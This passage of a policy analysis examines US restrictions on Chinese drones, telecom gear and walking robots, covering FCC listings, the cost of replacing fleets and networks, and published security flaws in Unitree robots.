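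Strong precedent supports the FCC, because courts regularly dismiss challenges to staff decisions that the full Commission has not reviewed. But DJI is right about the practical effect, because a company can lose a year's sales while it waits for a decision from an agency that says it has no choice. *DOD Opposes DJI's Push To Undo FCC Product Ban* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has urged the FCC to turn DJI down. A drafter could avoid this dispute with one sentence that gives the agency 90 days to rule on an objection and treats silence as a refusal that the supplier can challenge in court.

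### Secret evidence and the supplier's chance to answer

A government may have information about a supplier that it cannot publish without exposing an informant or an intercepted message. The Pentagon also argued in the Hesai case that a company with advance notice could hide its ties by moving assets into new firms or concealing who owns them. The court found this unconvincing for Hesai, which is publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was watching it, but the danger is real with a small trading company.

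Secrecy also hurts the government, because a company can often correct mistakes about itself that nobody else would notice. The Pentagon inferred from the news article that DJI was collecting subsidies. DJI's lawyers told the court that the company had never received anything through that recognition, but the judges gave this no weight because it was only counsel's assertion. If the Pentagon had shown DJI the article before the listing, DJI could have put its accounts on the record, and the Pentagon would have had to address them or drop the point. Judges can read classified pages, but they cannot easily tell which statements the company could disprove.

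The Hesai ruling offers a reasonable compromise, in which the supplier sees the unclassified evidence in advance and a judge reads the rest in private. The DJI ruling lets the district judge decide whether the company or its lawyers should see any of the classified record. This procedure hinders the government little, since both companies stayed on the list throughout. Urgency is rarely a good reason to skip it in procurement, because a ministry that distrusts a supplier can usually delay a purchase for the few weeks that a reply takes. Urgency is a stronger argument when the equipment is already running and could fail on command. In that case, a rule could allow the equipment to be isolated immediately, with the hearing afterwards.

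Officials should also make sure that at least one public reason is enough to justify the decision by itself. The Pentagon's finding about subsidies survived because anyone could read the evidence for it, but its finding about the defence industry is in doubt because nobody outside the government knows the basis for it.

The reason given for a rule should also match the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A company's status as a recognized technology centre shows that the Chinese state favours it, but doesn't show whether its drones leak pictures or accept hostile updates. The section 1260H list is a defensible way to keep Pentagon money from companies that help China's military, but a hospital misuses it by treating it as a list of insecure products.

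### By company, by country or for every foreign maker

Rules that name companies are the easiest to justify, because officials can point to the companies' conduct, but also the easiest to get around. In October 2025 the technology site The Verge reported on Xtra, a company whose cameras closely resembled DJI's. The following March the FCC began investigating whether Xtra was selling copies of DJI hardware with DJI's code pasted in. In May it sent similar inquiries to seven companies it suspected of selling copies of equipment from the makers Congress had named. None of the eight answered as directed, and in July the FCC blocked them from seeking new authorizations and proposed to ban their existing products. The allegations remain unproven, but the case shows how a named-company rule works in practice. Journalists found the lookalikes, and the regulator took nine months or more to act while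 the products stayed on sale.

The December entry covers the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, so relabelling a DJI product gives it no legal protection, but proving who made it is difficult. A buyer can partly check this at the tender stage by asking who signs the product's software updates, since a relabelled device usually still depends on its original maker for them.

Under a country rule, officials don't have to prove a link between two companies. They only need to establish where the maker is based or who controls it, and a new brand name changes neither. XAG, a Chinese crop-drone maker and the ninth company in the FCC's July proposal, asked for 60 more days to answer two of the agency's questions because Chinese export controls might forbid it to reply without permission from China's Ministry of Commerce. The FCC responded that American law has no exception for this. XAG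 was telling a foreign regulator that its home government may decide what it can disclose. That isn't evidence of spying, but it supports a country rule better than the disputed wording of China's intelligence law does.

Country rules are weak when companies produce abroad. If a rule tests where a product is assembled, a Chinese company can pass by moving final assembly to Malaysia or Mexico. If it tests control instead, officials must again trace owners and software teams, though only for one country's firms.

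A rule against every foreign maker stops companies from avoiding it through third countries, but it gives them a new reason to lie about where their products are made. By July 2026 the FCC had opened its first revocation case against a drone company, Odyssey Robot, for allegedly misrepresenting its products as American-made. Such rules also burden makers in allied countries. A Norwegian company that has won clearance loses it if it breaks its promise to move production to the United States, even if its drone is as secure as before.

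Security and industrial policy are hard to separate here. In January the Pentagon described the drones on the Blue UAS list as having met the highest security standards, yet it gave their exemption an end date. It explained that relying on any foreign country for critical parts leaves the American drone industry vulnerable, and that it would reassess whether the imports threatened that industry. A foreign drone could therefore meet every security standard and still lose its exemption because American factories needed the orders. The FCC reasoned similarly in July, when it tentatively concluded that if its proposed sales ban caused a noticeable shortage, the shortage would encourage domestic investment and so bring an economic benefit. If even a shortage counts as a benefit, almost no economic result can count against the policy.

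Supporting domestic industry can be a legitimate aim, because dependence on a foreign factory is a harm, as Skydio learned when China cut off its batteries. The FCC reports that more than $4 billion has gone to American drone and component makers since the listing. But dependence on Norway is a different risk from dependence on China. A drafter who wants both security and domestic production would do better to write two provisions, one that restricts suppliers under a hostile government and another that funds or reserves purchases from domestic factories. Each can then have its own evidence and end date, and an allied maker that passes the security test need not lose its market because a local competitor needs orders.

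## Counting the cost of replacement: telecom networks and drone fleets

Rules that reserve purchases for domestic factories cost money, as do bans written purely for security, and the institution that has to replace its equipment usually pays. Many of the quoted cost estimates are unreliable. American carriers first estimated the cost of replacing telecom equipment at little more than a third of the costs the government later approved, and opponents of the drone bans have repeated a total that is inconsistent with the known fleets and prices.

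### A break-even calculation for a fire service

Substitution cost is everything an institution gives up by replacing a restricted product. The price difference is the easiest part to find. The institution also has to make the new product work with its other systems, train staff, manage without equipment until delivery and accept whatever the new product can't do. A foreign government may also retaliate against the new supplier. The benefit of a ban is the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent, multiplied by the damage that harm would do. Nobody can measure that probability well, so it is more useful to add up the cost first and then ask how likely the harm would have to be to justify that cost.

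Suppose a fire service must immediately replace 20 Chinese drones that are halfway through a four-year life. They cost $4,000 each, a price between the roughly $3,200 that Miami-Dade Fire Rescue paid, based on figures in The Droning Company, and the roughly $4,800 that the Broward County sheriff's office paid, based on figures in DroneXL (2023). An approved replacement costs $15,000, about the average the Interior Department paid in 2023, according to *Federal Lands* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The service flies 200 missions a year, and using a helicopter or a crew on foot instead costs $500 more per mission. The new drones arrive after six months, a delay Interior also experienced, and cannot do one in ten of the jobs. The other assumptions are invented.

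| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | 20 drones × ($15,000 − $4,000) | $220,000 |
| Unused life of the old drones | 20 × $4,000 × ½ | $40,000 |
| Integration (chargers, mounts, software) | 20 × $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Training | 20 pilots × 3 days × $500 | $30,000 |
| Delay | 100 missions × $500 | $50,000 |
| Lost capability | 10% of 700 missions × $500 | $35,000 |
| Retaliation against the new supplier | 10% chance of losing another 100 missions | $5,000 |
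| Total | | $420,000 |

Suppose someone at the maker might disable the drones during a major wildfire, which would add $5 million to the damage. The ban breaks even if the chance of this over the four years is $420,000 ÷ $5 million, or 8.4 per cent, which is about 2 per cent a year. For a leak of footage that would cost the service $500,000, the chance would have to be 84 per cent.

Those figures hold only if replacement removes the whole risk. An approved drone also has an update channel that outsiders can break into. If replacement removes only half the risk, the break-even chance of sabotage doubles to almost 17 per cent.

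The case for a ban is also much weaker when the alternative is a cheaper precaution rather than doing nothing. Suppose the service could remove 80 per cent of the risk by flying offline and testing each update, at a cost of $20,000. The ban would then cost another $400,000 to remove the remaining 20 per cent, and would be worth it only if the original chance of sabotage were above 40 per cent. A rule that applied only to new purchases would also be cheaper, because the service would save the $40,000 value of the drones' unused life and most of the $50,000 cost of delay, and would pay the higher prices two years later.

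Sabotage is most likely in a war, when it would hit every customer at once. Fire services could not then borrow drones from their neighbours, so each would suffer more damage. A national government has to count this extra damage, which a single fire service can leave out, so a ministry should do the calculation for the whole country and for the worst plausible moment. Doing so lowers the break-even probability most for equipment that many institutions depend on at the same time, such as phone networks.

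### Removing Huawei and ZTE from American networks

In late 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse American carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment. That was slightly more than the roughly $1.8 billion carriers had estimated in an FCC survey published that September. Their detailed applications came to far more. The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion but could at first allocate only about 39.5 per cent of that amount, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

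In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The agency took the loan in March 2025 and repaid it in September 2026, partly with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction. Full funding gave smaller carriers, with two million customers or fewer, one year to finish removing the equipment, until 8 May 2026. By mid-June, almost eight years after Congress barred federal agencies from buying the same equipment, these carriers had certified complete removal for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42 per cent.

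Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* reports that the extensions lasted at most six months and that the FCC planned no more. The last of the 26 should therefore have expired in early November. The telecom company Level 3, which entered the programme only in 2025, received less than 30 per cent of its approved costs and has until May 2027.

Carriers also faced obstacles other than money. About 35 per cent of those that filed the latest status updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier. They described price rises, long waits and competition with other buyers. The programme probably caused some of this competition, since its deadline sent many carriers to the same few suppliers in the same year. About 15 per cent reported a shortage of workers, 15 per cent bad weather and 11 per cent slow permits or trouble getting access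 to sites.

The $4.98 billion is an estimate. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, and the final cost is still unknown because carriers with unfinished work have more invoices to send. But the first budget covered well under half of the approved cost estimates, and the shortfall left equipment in place that the government considered a threat. A drafter should get detailed estimates from operators before fixing a budget, or let the funding rise with the estimates, and should stagger the deadlines if only a few suppliers can provide replacements.

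### British and European estimates

The British government estimated a cost of up to £2 billion. BT said in January 2020 that the limits on Huawei would cost it about £500 million over five years, and in July that it could absorb the stricter removal order within that sum. The long deadline helps explain why BT's estimate did not rise, since an operator with seven years to remove its base stations can replace many of them when it would have upgraded them anyway.

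Estimates for Europe differ far more. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, put the extra cost of building Europe's 5G networks without Chinese suppliers at €55 billion. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy and a persistent critic of Huawei, put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment in Europe's existing networks at about $3.5 billion. Huawei paid for a third study, in which Oxford Economics estimated that excluding a major supplier would raise the cost of 5G investment by between 8 and 29 per cent, depending on the country.

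Each figure suited the interests or views of the organization behind it, but the large gap between the first two comes mainly from what they measured. The GSMA counted higher prices for new equipment across the whole market once a big competitor had gone, while Strand Consult counted equipment that operators had already installed. A ministry that wants to remove old equipment and bar the supplier from future contracts faces both costs, so it should ask operators for the two figures separately.

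### Florida's grounded drones

In December 2022 Florida published a list of approved drone makers that left out DJI, and gave public agencies until 1 January to stop flying drones from any other maker. A wider rule against drones from "countries of concern" took effect in April 2023. Opponents most often quote $200 million as the value of the drones Florida threw away. The Miami Herald's *Florida police aren’t happy that DeSantis administration rule grounds popular drones* traces that figure to one lawmaker's estimate of everything public agencies had spent on DJI drones over the years.

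The true value of the grounded drones was probably a small fraction of the $200 million figure. Broward's 63 had cost $300,000, and Miami-Dade's police and fire services had paid a little over $200,000 for 41. Even 400 agencies with fleets as large as Broward's would have spent only $120 million, and most agencies had far fewer drones. Tampa's police, for example, grounded seven.

The $25 million that Florida provided for replacements may have come close to covering the aircraft themselves, though agencies also needed to retrain pilots and buy new accessories. At $15,000 each, that money would buy more than 1,600 drones. The state collected more than 500 banned drones and passed them to the US Special Operations Command for target practice, and some agencies may have kept theirs in storage. DroneXL contrasts the $25 million with the $200 million, as if agencies had got back an eighth of what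 they lost, which may overstate the shortfall.

Police complained more about quality than about money. Sergeant David Cruz of the Orlando police told state senators that his department had lost no DJI drone in five years, but had lost five drones from two approved makers in about a year and a half, according to DroneXL. If the department flew about as much each year and both kinds were equally reliable, the chance of all five losses falling in the later period would be less than one in a thousand. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the losses, although Cruz gave no flight hours and opposed the ban. A colonel from Palm Beach County said an approved drone had caught fire in a deputy's car while unplugged. A sergeant from Collier County said the infrared camera on American drones was too poor for safe flying at night.

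Pedro Allende, the official in charge, defended the ban by calling Florida a "high-value target" and citing the federal bans, but he could not explain to senators how the drones would send confidential information to China. One senator pointed out that much of what police drones record is a public record in Florida anyway. Allende might have been right about the danger, but the state had not said what harm it expected or how large it would be, so nobody could compare that harm with the cost of the ban.

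### The Interior Department's fleet

The Interior Department's experience is the best documented, because the department kept purchase and flight records before and after its fleet was grounded in October 2019. In a January 2021 internal memo, its staff complained that drones on the Pentagon's approved list cost 8 to 14 times as much as the department's old ones. They said that relying on the approved drones would cut the department's sensor capability by 95 per cent and meet about 20 per cent of its needs, because the makers had designed them for soldiers. The *Financial Times* first published these figures, and McNabb also quotes them.

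The multiples overstated the price increase for the drones Interior later bought. GAO calculated that Interior paid an average of about $2,600 per drone from 2017 to 2020, in 2023 dollars, and $15,113 in 2023, a little under six times as much. Even the list prices in DroneDJ's *Interior Department* (2021) imply a range of about 4 to 10 times. NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, estimated two to six times for its own purchases.

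The ratio also falls when the special equipment costs more than the aircraft. In 2019, Interior paid about $52,000 for a drone equipped to start controlled fires, which burn off vegetation before a wildfire reaches it. In 2024, a similar drone that met all but one of the rules cost $86,000, about two-thirds more. Drafters should therefore ask for prices by type of mission, since an average multiple can be too high or too low for a particular one.

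GAO did not test the memo's claim about sensors, but officials' accounts to GAO support a weaker version of it. The Bureau of Land Management could not find approved drones that could carry some of its specialized sensors. The US Geological Survey had found no adequate replacement drones for monitoring volcanoes and floods. Early approved models sometimes crashed abruptly because of propeller faults, although by early 2024 officials had identified more reliable ones.

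The Interior Department exempted emergencies from the grounding, so its drones could still fly over wildfires. The ban harmed fire work anyway, because it stopped the department from renewing its fleet. The drones last three to five years, and by 2024 nearly all those in the four bureaus that flew most were at least five years old. The National Park Service ordered new ones for fire work in March 2024 and expected them in October, probably too late for that year's fires. Crews turned to helicopters for some controlled burns, which meant three people flying low, sometimes in smoke, to do a job that a drone can do.

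Interior let staff resume ordinary flights with the old drones in October 2022, but the number of flights did not recover. According to GAO, the four bureaus made 8,741 flights in 2019 and 3,655 in 2023, the first full year after the grounding ended. GAO notes that other causes may have contributed, but three of the bureaus had lost trained pilots, who must practise regularly to stay qualified, and all four were short of aircraft.

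Officials had also learned to expect another ban. Congress allowed Interior to buy cheaper Chinese drones for wildfires, but the department hesitated to use the exemption in case a later law grounded the drones again. Staff at the Geological Survey lost interest in expensive drones for the same reason. An exemption is of little use to buyers who don't trust it to last, so drafters should guarantee a period of use for each exempt purchase.

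### Prices and supply since the December 2025 listing

After the FCC's listing, dealers could still sell most models that already had authorization. The listing's effects will grow as those models age and are not replaced by new ones. Inman and colleagues warned that some companies might also stop offering technical support in the United States.

Prices had started to rise before the listing. In a survey by Pilot Institute, a drone training school, about 46 per cent of one group of operators said they had seen noticeably higher prices for DJI drones or parts over the previous year, Commercial UAV News reports. The 8,056 respondents were volunteers, so operators worried about a ban were probably over-represented. After the listing, the University of California's agricultural extension service, UC ANR, told drone users that non-Chinese equivalents could cost 5 to 10 times more with little extra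 function, and might take a long time to arrive.

Since 3 September 2026 the United States has charged an additional duty of 100 per cent on imported drones with thermal cameras, according to Thomson Reuters' *United States announces Section 232 tariffs on unmanned aircraft systems* (2026). These are the drones that fire services use most, and their cameras find people and hot spots through smoke. Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, notes lower rates for some trading partners and a 180-day delay for makers that the Pentagon or the FCC has approved. Foreign drones that have passed the government's security checks will therefore become more expensive in 2027 if they come from a country without a lower rate.

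### China's sanctions on Skydio

Buyers who replaced DJI drones with American ones did not always escape dependence on China. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, for selling to Taiwan, where its only customer was the fire service. Skydio assembled its drones in the United States and had moved most of its component supply out of China, but it still bought its batteries there. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, chief executive Adam Bry told customers that the company would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. He extended their warranties and software licences to compensate.

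A small drone flies for well under an hour on a charge, so a police team with one battery has to land and wait for it to recharge. According to DIGITIMES, Skydio's only battery supplier was a Dongguan factory owned by the Japanese company TDK. Japanese ownership did not protect the supply, because the Chinese government could give orders to a factory on its territory. A buyer worried about retaliation should therefore ask where each essential part is made and whether a second source exists.

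China was responding to the sales to Taiwan, not to an American purchasing ban, so the case shows that China can retaliate but not that a ban provokes retaliation. Several drone parts are still exposed to that risk. The US Commerce Department found that American drone production depends heavily on foreign motors, batteries and speed controllers, which regulate the motors. The motors need strong magnets, and the headline of Gulf News' *300,000 drones ordered* puts China's share of those magnets at 98 per cent. An institution that switches to a domestic drone with Chinese motors reduces the risk of a hostile update but keeps much of the risk of losing supplies.

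### Whether bans create a domestic industry

Supporters of the bans expect domestic makers to sell more once Chinese drones are gone, and to lower their prices as they grow. Federal restrictions are old enough to test part of this. The average price Interior paid for a drone rose from $14,201 in 2022 to $15,113 in 2023, at least three years after the department stopped buying Chinese drones. The increase is not surprising, because the department bought only 850 drones of all kinds in seven years, too few to pay for a motor factory.

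Local agencies kept buying Chinese drones unless their state stopped them. In 2020, estimates of DJI's share among public safety agencies ran as high as 90 per cent, according to FLYING's *Drone Pilots Fear Worst After Foreign Equipment Ban*. In the 2025 survey, only 3 per cent of public safety agencies with drones had no DJI aircraft, Commercial UAV News reports. The two figures measure different things, but neither suggests that years of federal bans had reduced these agencies' reliance on DJI.

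Farming gives a better test, because DJI's supply there did collapse. In 2025 US customs blocked shipments of its crop-spraying drones over suspected forced labour, which DJI denies. Sales of new spray drones of all brands fell by 59 per cent, from about 8,950 to 3,711, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI* (2026). American makers' market share nearly quadrupled, but their sales grew by much less because the market had shrunk by more than half. Two other Chinese makers, XAG and EAVision, gained most, and an executive who supplies software to American makers attributed their rise in share to the gap DJI had left. Farmers sprayed 59 per cent more land by drone than the year before, so they evidently used their existing machines more.

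American output has grown fastest where the government has bought drones as well as banning them. Congress gave the Pentagon $2.5 billion for small drones, after years in which the military rarely spent more than $100 million, according to Senator Roger Wicker in *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival*. More than $1 billion of that money goes to the Drone Dominance programme, which orders cheap attack drones from the winners of its competitions. The first round led to orders for 22,320 drones from eleven makers, due within four and a half months. After more than five months, the makers had delivered 13,440 and only three had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026).

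The likely reason was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from permitted countries. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, told Reuters that "the vast majority" of drones bought in an earlier phase probably contained Chinese motors, Stone reports. The Pentagon banned such motors from the second round, and in September announced plans to buy about 60,000 drones from its winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). So the new demand has produced assembly lines within months, but parts factories are taking longer. Private investment has started, though. In April 2026 Skydio promised to invest $3.5 billion over five years, including about $1 billion in American-made components, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI drone company Skydio announces $3.5 billion investment in US manufacturing* (2026).

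Supporters reply that these are the costs of starting late. China spent tens of billions of dollars on subsidies and took more than 90 per cent of the world market for small non-military drones, according to remarks at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). Its competitors remained too small to produce cheaply, and American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much. If that is right, today's price gap is partly the result of dependence on China and will shrink as production grows. Metz said that going from zero to the nearly 200,000 drones his programme will have ordered by February 2027 is much harder than expanding afterwards. The Pentagon plans for the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders rise from 30,000 to 150,000, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

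The argument is reasonable. If the price of an approved camera drone fell in the same proportion, from $15,000 to $6,900, the fire service in the example would pay $58,000 more instead of $220,000 more, and the break-even chance of sabotage would drop from 8.4 to about 5 per cent. But attack drones are simple machines that armies use once and buy by the hundred thousand. The price of a drone with a good thermal camera, which a fire service flies for years, may not fall as much.

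Each fire service would do better to wait until prices fall, but if they all wait, the orders that should bring prices down never come. A national government can solve this by placing early orders itself or covering the extra cost for early buyers. If it simply bans cheaper foreign drones, fire services and park rangers pay for its industrial policy out of budgets meant for other things. The Interior Department's records suggest that many will fly less as a result.

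## Deciding on foreign robots

Few police forces, hospitals or utilities own a walking robot yet, so a government can still restrict these machines without having to ground a fleet already in use, as happened with Florida's police drones. The United States restricted them in July 2026, based partly on tests of robots made by Unitree, a Hangzhou company that sells four-legged robots and humanoids. Laboratories, universities and some police departments already use Unitree's robots, according to Particle News.

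### What a walking robot adds to the drone problem

Small drones usually fly outdoors while a pilot watches, but robot dogs and humanoids work inside buildings, next to people, and stay there between jobs. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the sensors on Unitree's G1 humanoid include a depth camera, two microphones and a lidar scanner. The robot's software combines their data into a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, and the robot has no light or sound to show when it is recording. A G1 that moves around a hospital would therefore hold a floor plan of the areas it visits, such as the pharmacy.

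A hijacked humanoid robot could also hurt people. A hijacked drone can crash into someone, but a humanoid has arms and works within reach of patients or officers, so a hostile command could cause harm at any point in a normal shift.

Unitree's G1 robot is online almost permanently. Its software connects to the company's servers within five seconds of starting and reconnects by itself after an interruption. An AI model steers many of these robots by turning camera images or spoken orders into movement. Engineers can read ordinary program code, as they did with DJI's apps, but they cannot tell from a model's trained parameters how it will behave. Some of the AI may also run on the maker's servers, in which case a firewall that blocks the maker also disables the functions that depend on it.

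### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre took apart the software of Unitree's Go1 robot dog, examined a working machine, and published their report in 2025. They found a preinstalled program for CloudSail, a remote-access service run by the Chinese company Zhexi Technology, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Once the robot had an internet connection, the program opened a tunnel that let someone elsewhere operate the robot and look through its cameras.

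Anyone with the right access key could use the tunnel to reach the robot and the network it was on, according to the security advisory *CVE-2025-2894*. Unitree's documentation did not mention the tunnel, and owners could not opt out of it. CyberInsider reports that the cheapest Go1 had the same software as the research version, which Unitree sold to universities for $8,500. Unitree cancelled the key two days after the researchers reported the problem.

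The second discovery, which the researchers called UniPwn, concerned how a new robot joins its owner's Wi-Fi. The owner sends the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth. Unitree encrypted this exchange with the same key in every robot, and the robots passed the name and password to their operating system without checking them. A nearby attacker could therefore send a command disguised as a password, and the robot would run it with full administrator rights.

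The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way, and those could then infect others. The researchers presented this as a possibility and did not report an outbreak. A firewall would not stop it, because Bluetooth signals travel directly between the robots. If police sent one of these robots to watch a suspect, the suspect could be close enough to attack it.

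Unitree reacted much more slowly this time. According to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025, and on 20 July it indicated that a repair might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree then stopped answering. The researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Particle News reports, Unitree acknowledged the problems, said it had completed most of the repairs and promised updates soon. The sudden progress suggests that the company could have fixed the flaw sooner but had not made it a priority.

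Mayoral-Vilches's employer, the robot-security company Alias Robotics, studied the G1 in the same month. Its researchers dismantled the robot, analysed its software, and on 9 September recorded ten minutes of the data its programs sent, capturing it just before encryption. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that every five minutes the robot sent a status message of about 4,500 bytes, containing the battery's condition, joint angles and temperatures, and a list of running programs. The robot did not notify its owner of these reports, and the owner could not easily switch them off, because the settings file was encrypted and a supervising program restarted anything the owner stopped.

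The two papers also report that the robot transmitted to its main server at about 1.03 megabits per second, or about 77 million bytes in ten minutes. But the longer paper gives a total of 187,378 bytes for those ten minutes, about 400 times less. The two figures cannot both be right for the same recording. If the smaller one is correct, the robot was not sending video. Even a compressed phone call of that length would need about three times as many bytes. The status messages account for perhaps 14,000 bytes, so most of the smaller total would be something else, possibly routine signals that keep a connection open.

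The longer paper concludes that using such a robot is "equivalent to installing a foreign intelligence collection platform". The evidence does not go that far, since the shorter paper concedes that the researchers could not confirm that audio, video or maps left the robot. The papers place the receiving servers in China, but the settings file lists a separate address for China and uses one labelled "global" by default. A buyer should therefore check where its own robot's data goes. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest, since it develops the kind of defensive AI that both papers argue owners need. Even so, its researchers called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. If they are right, a buyer who replaces a Unitree robot with another brand may get a less secure one.

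### Negligence or intent

UniPwn looks like negligence, because a maker that wanted secret access to its customers' robots would be unlikely to choose a weakness that works only from nearby and that any stranger can exploit. The G1's voice assistant has a similar weakness. It does not check the identity of the server it connects to, so an impostor could intercept the conversation.

The Go1 tunnel is harder to excuse. Somebody installed it on purpose without telling customers, so "backdoor" is a fair word for it. But it may have been meant for remote repair. As ZME Science notes, Makris and Finisterre do not say in their report whether the tunnel was deliberate spying or bad design. To prove spying, investigators would need connection records showing that Unitree or a Chinese agency had entered customers' robots uninvited. Cancelling the key closed the tunnel but did not show whether it was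 meant for spying.

The G1's status messages were deliberate too, but they carried battery and joint data, which a maker would want for maintenance. Sending them without notice is a privacy failing. Audio, images or maps sent to Unitree while the owner was using no function that needed them would be evidence of something worse. A laboratory could look for this by repeating the Alias recording over several weeks in rooms where people talk.

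Severity scores do not help with this question. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.3 out of 10 (high) in *CVE-2025-35027* and the Go1 tunnel 6.6 (medium) in *CVE-2025-2894*. The scores measure how much damage an attacker could do, but a procurement officer worried about a hostile manufacturer should be more troubled by the tunnel.

### The American listing of 28 July 2026

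The FCC put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its Covered List, which keeps new models off the American market. To explain the decision, the FCC (2026) repeated the security agencies' warnings that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that the robots' network connections endangered critical infrastructure because hostile actors could collect data on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

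K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists the incidents the agencies cited for the second reason: the Go1 tunnel, the Bluetooth flaw, and a weakness discovered in early 2026 that gave outsiders access to cameras, microphones and home maps in thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. These incidents are good reasons to demand better security from robot makers, but weaker reasons for a test based on where a robot and its parts are made, because an American factory can also ship every robot with the same key.

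The entry covers robots that move over the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds with their docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second and software for navigation or data collection. That software includes any AI model, whether it runs on the robot or elsewhere. The entry excludes drones, underwater vehicles, road vehicles, trains, fixed factory robots and medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). So a surgical robot does not need clearance, but a robot that carries medicines between wards does unless the FDA regulates it.

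Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers also fall under the definition, and their inclusion was probably deliberate. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that the agencies relied partly on a case involving household robots. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests instead that the inclusion may have been an accident.

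Robot components, unlike drone components, are not listed separately, so a company can still import a motor or a battery. But the origin of the parts helps determine whether the finished robot counts as foreign. Suppose an American company assembles a robot in Ohio from $10,000 worth of parts, $6,000 of them American, $3,000 Japanese and $1,000 Chinese. The American share is 60 per cent, below the required 65, so the robot counts as foreign. Parts from allied countries do not count towards the American share. If the company raised the share to 70 per cent, the robot would pass, but only for deliveries before 2029, when the threshold rises to 75. Under a separate rule adopted on 22 July, the FCC refuses authorization to any device with a computing part made by a company on the Covered List.

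The FCC's engineers applied a lesson from the drone listing by waiving the bar on software repairs for approved robots on the day of the robot listing. The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029, the same date as for drones. Hardware changes remain forbidden. A robot without authorization cannot go on sale, even if it was already in a warehouse on 28 July.

Foreign makers can ask for an exemption, but the process is stricter than for drones. Only the Pentagon can grant one, and there is no equivalent of the Blue UAS list. An applicant must promise new American jobs, factory space and investment, report on progress every quarter, and accept the Pentagon's decision as final. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the first exemptions, on 9 September, went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna.

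### The measure before Congress

The listing does not restrict federal purchases, but on 22 July, six days before it, the House of Representatives passed the GUARD Act as section 163 of its annual defence bill. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2026), the act would forbid the Pentagon to buy humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. It exempts medical devices that assist patients and industrial robots permanently installed in factories. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) describes the measure as a ban on the military's use of Chinese robots, but the provision Cleary describes covers purchases.

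The GUARD Act is not yet law. By 15 October, only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text and could still drop section 163.

Even if the measure survives, it will leave large gaps. The Pentagon could keep buying Chinese robot dogs, because they are not humanoids, unless another rule prevented it. Cleary thinks existing purchasing restrictions already limit the measure's practical effect. Neither the GUARD Act nor the listing would stop a federal prison or a national park from buying a Unitree robot dog of an approved model. A legislator worried about the Go1 tunnel would do better to write a rule that covers networked mobile robots of any shape and applies to every agency.

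### What it would cost to do without Chinese robots

Chinese makers hold about 85 per cent of the humanoid market, so most humanoids a buyer can order are Chinese, though the market is small and could change quickly.

The price gap is widest for small research machines. The Go1 cost between $2,500 and $8,500, according to CyberInsider. Boston Dynamics, the best-known American maker, put its robot dog Spot on sale in 2020 for $74,500. A university laboratory with $60,000 could have bought seven research versions of the Go1 but not one Spot. Spot carries more and copes better with bad weather, so comparing it with a Go1 exaggerates the cost of switching for a utility that inspects substations. But a laboratory that studies how robots learn to walk often needs several cheap machines that it can afford to break.

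A laboratory that changes robots also loses some of its earlier work and takes on new work that the purchase price doesn't include. Its control programs fit one machine's joints and weight, so its researchers may have to rewrite them, retrain their models and repeat experiments before they can compare new results with old ones.

For now, American laboratories can keep buying the robots they already use. Unitree told investors on 31 July that its main current products remained authorized but that future models might not be able to enter the United States (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The loss to laboratories will grow as the current models age, and drone sales suggest that it could come sooner. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60 to 70 per cent after DJI's listing, though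 customs seizures probably explain part of that fall.

The FCC has also proposed to cut from 4,000 to 40 the number of foreign robots that companies may import for research and development without authorization. Few university laboratories need 40 robots, so the change would mainly affect companies that test whole fleets.

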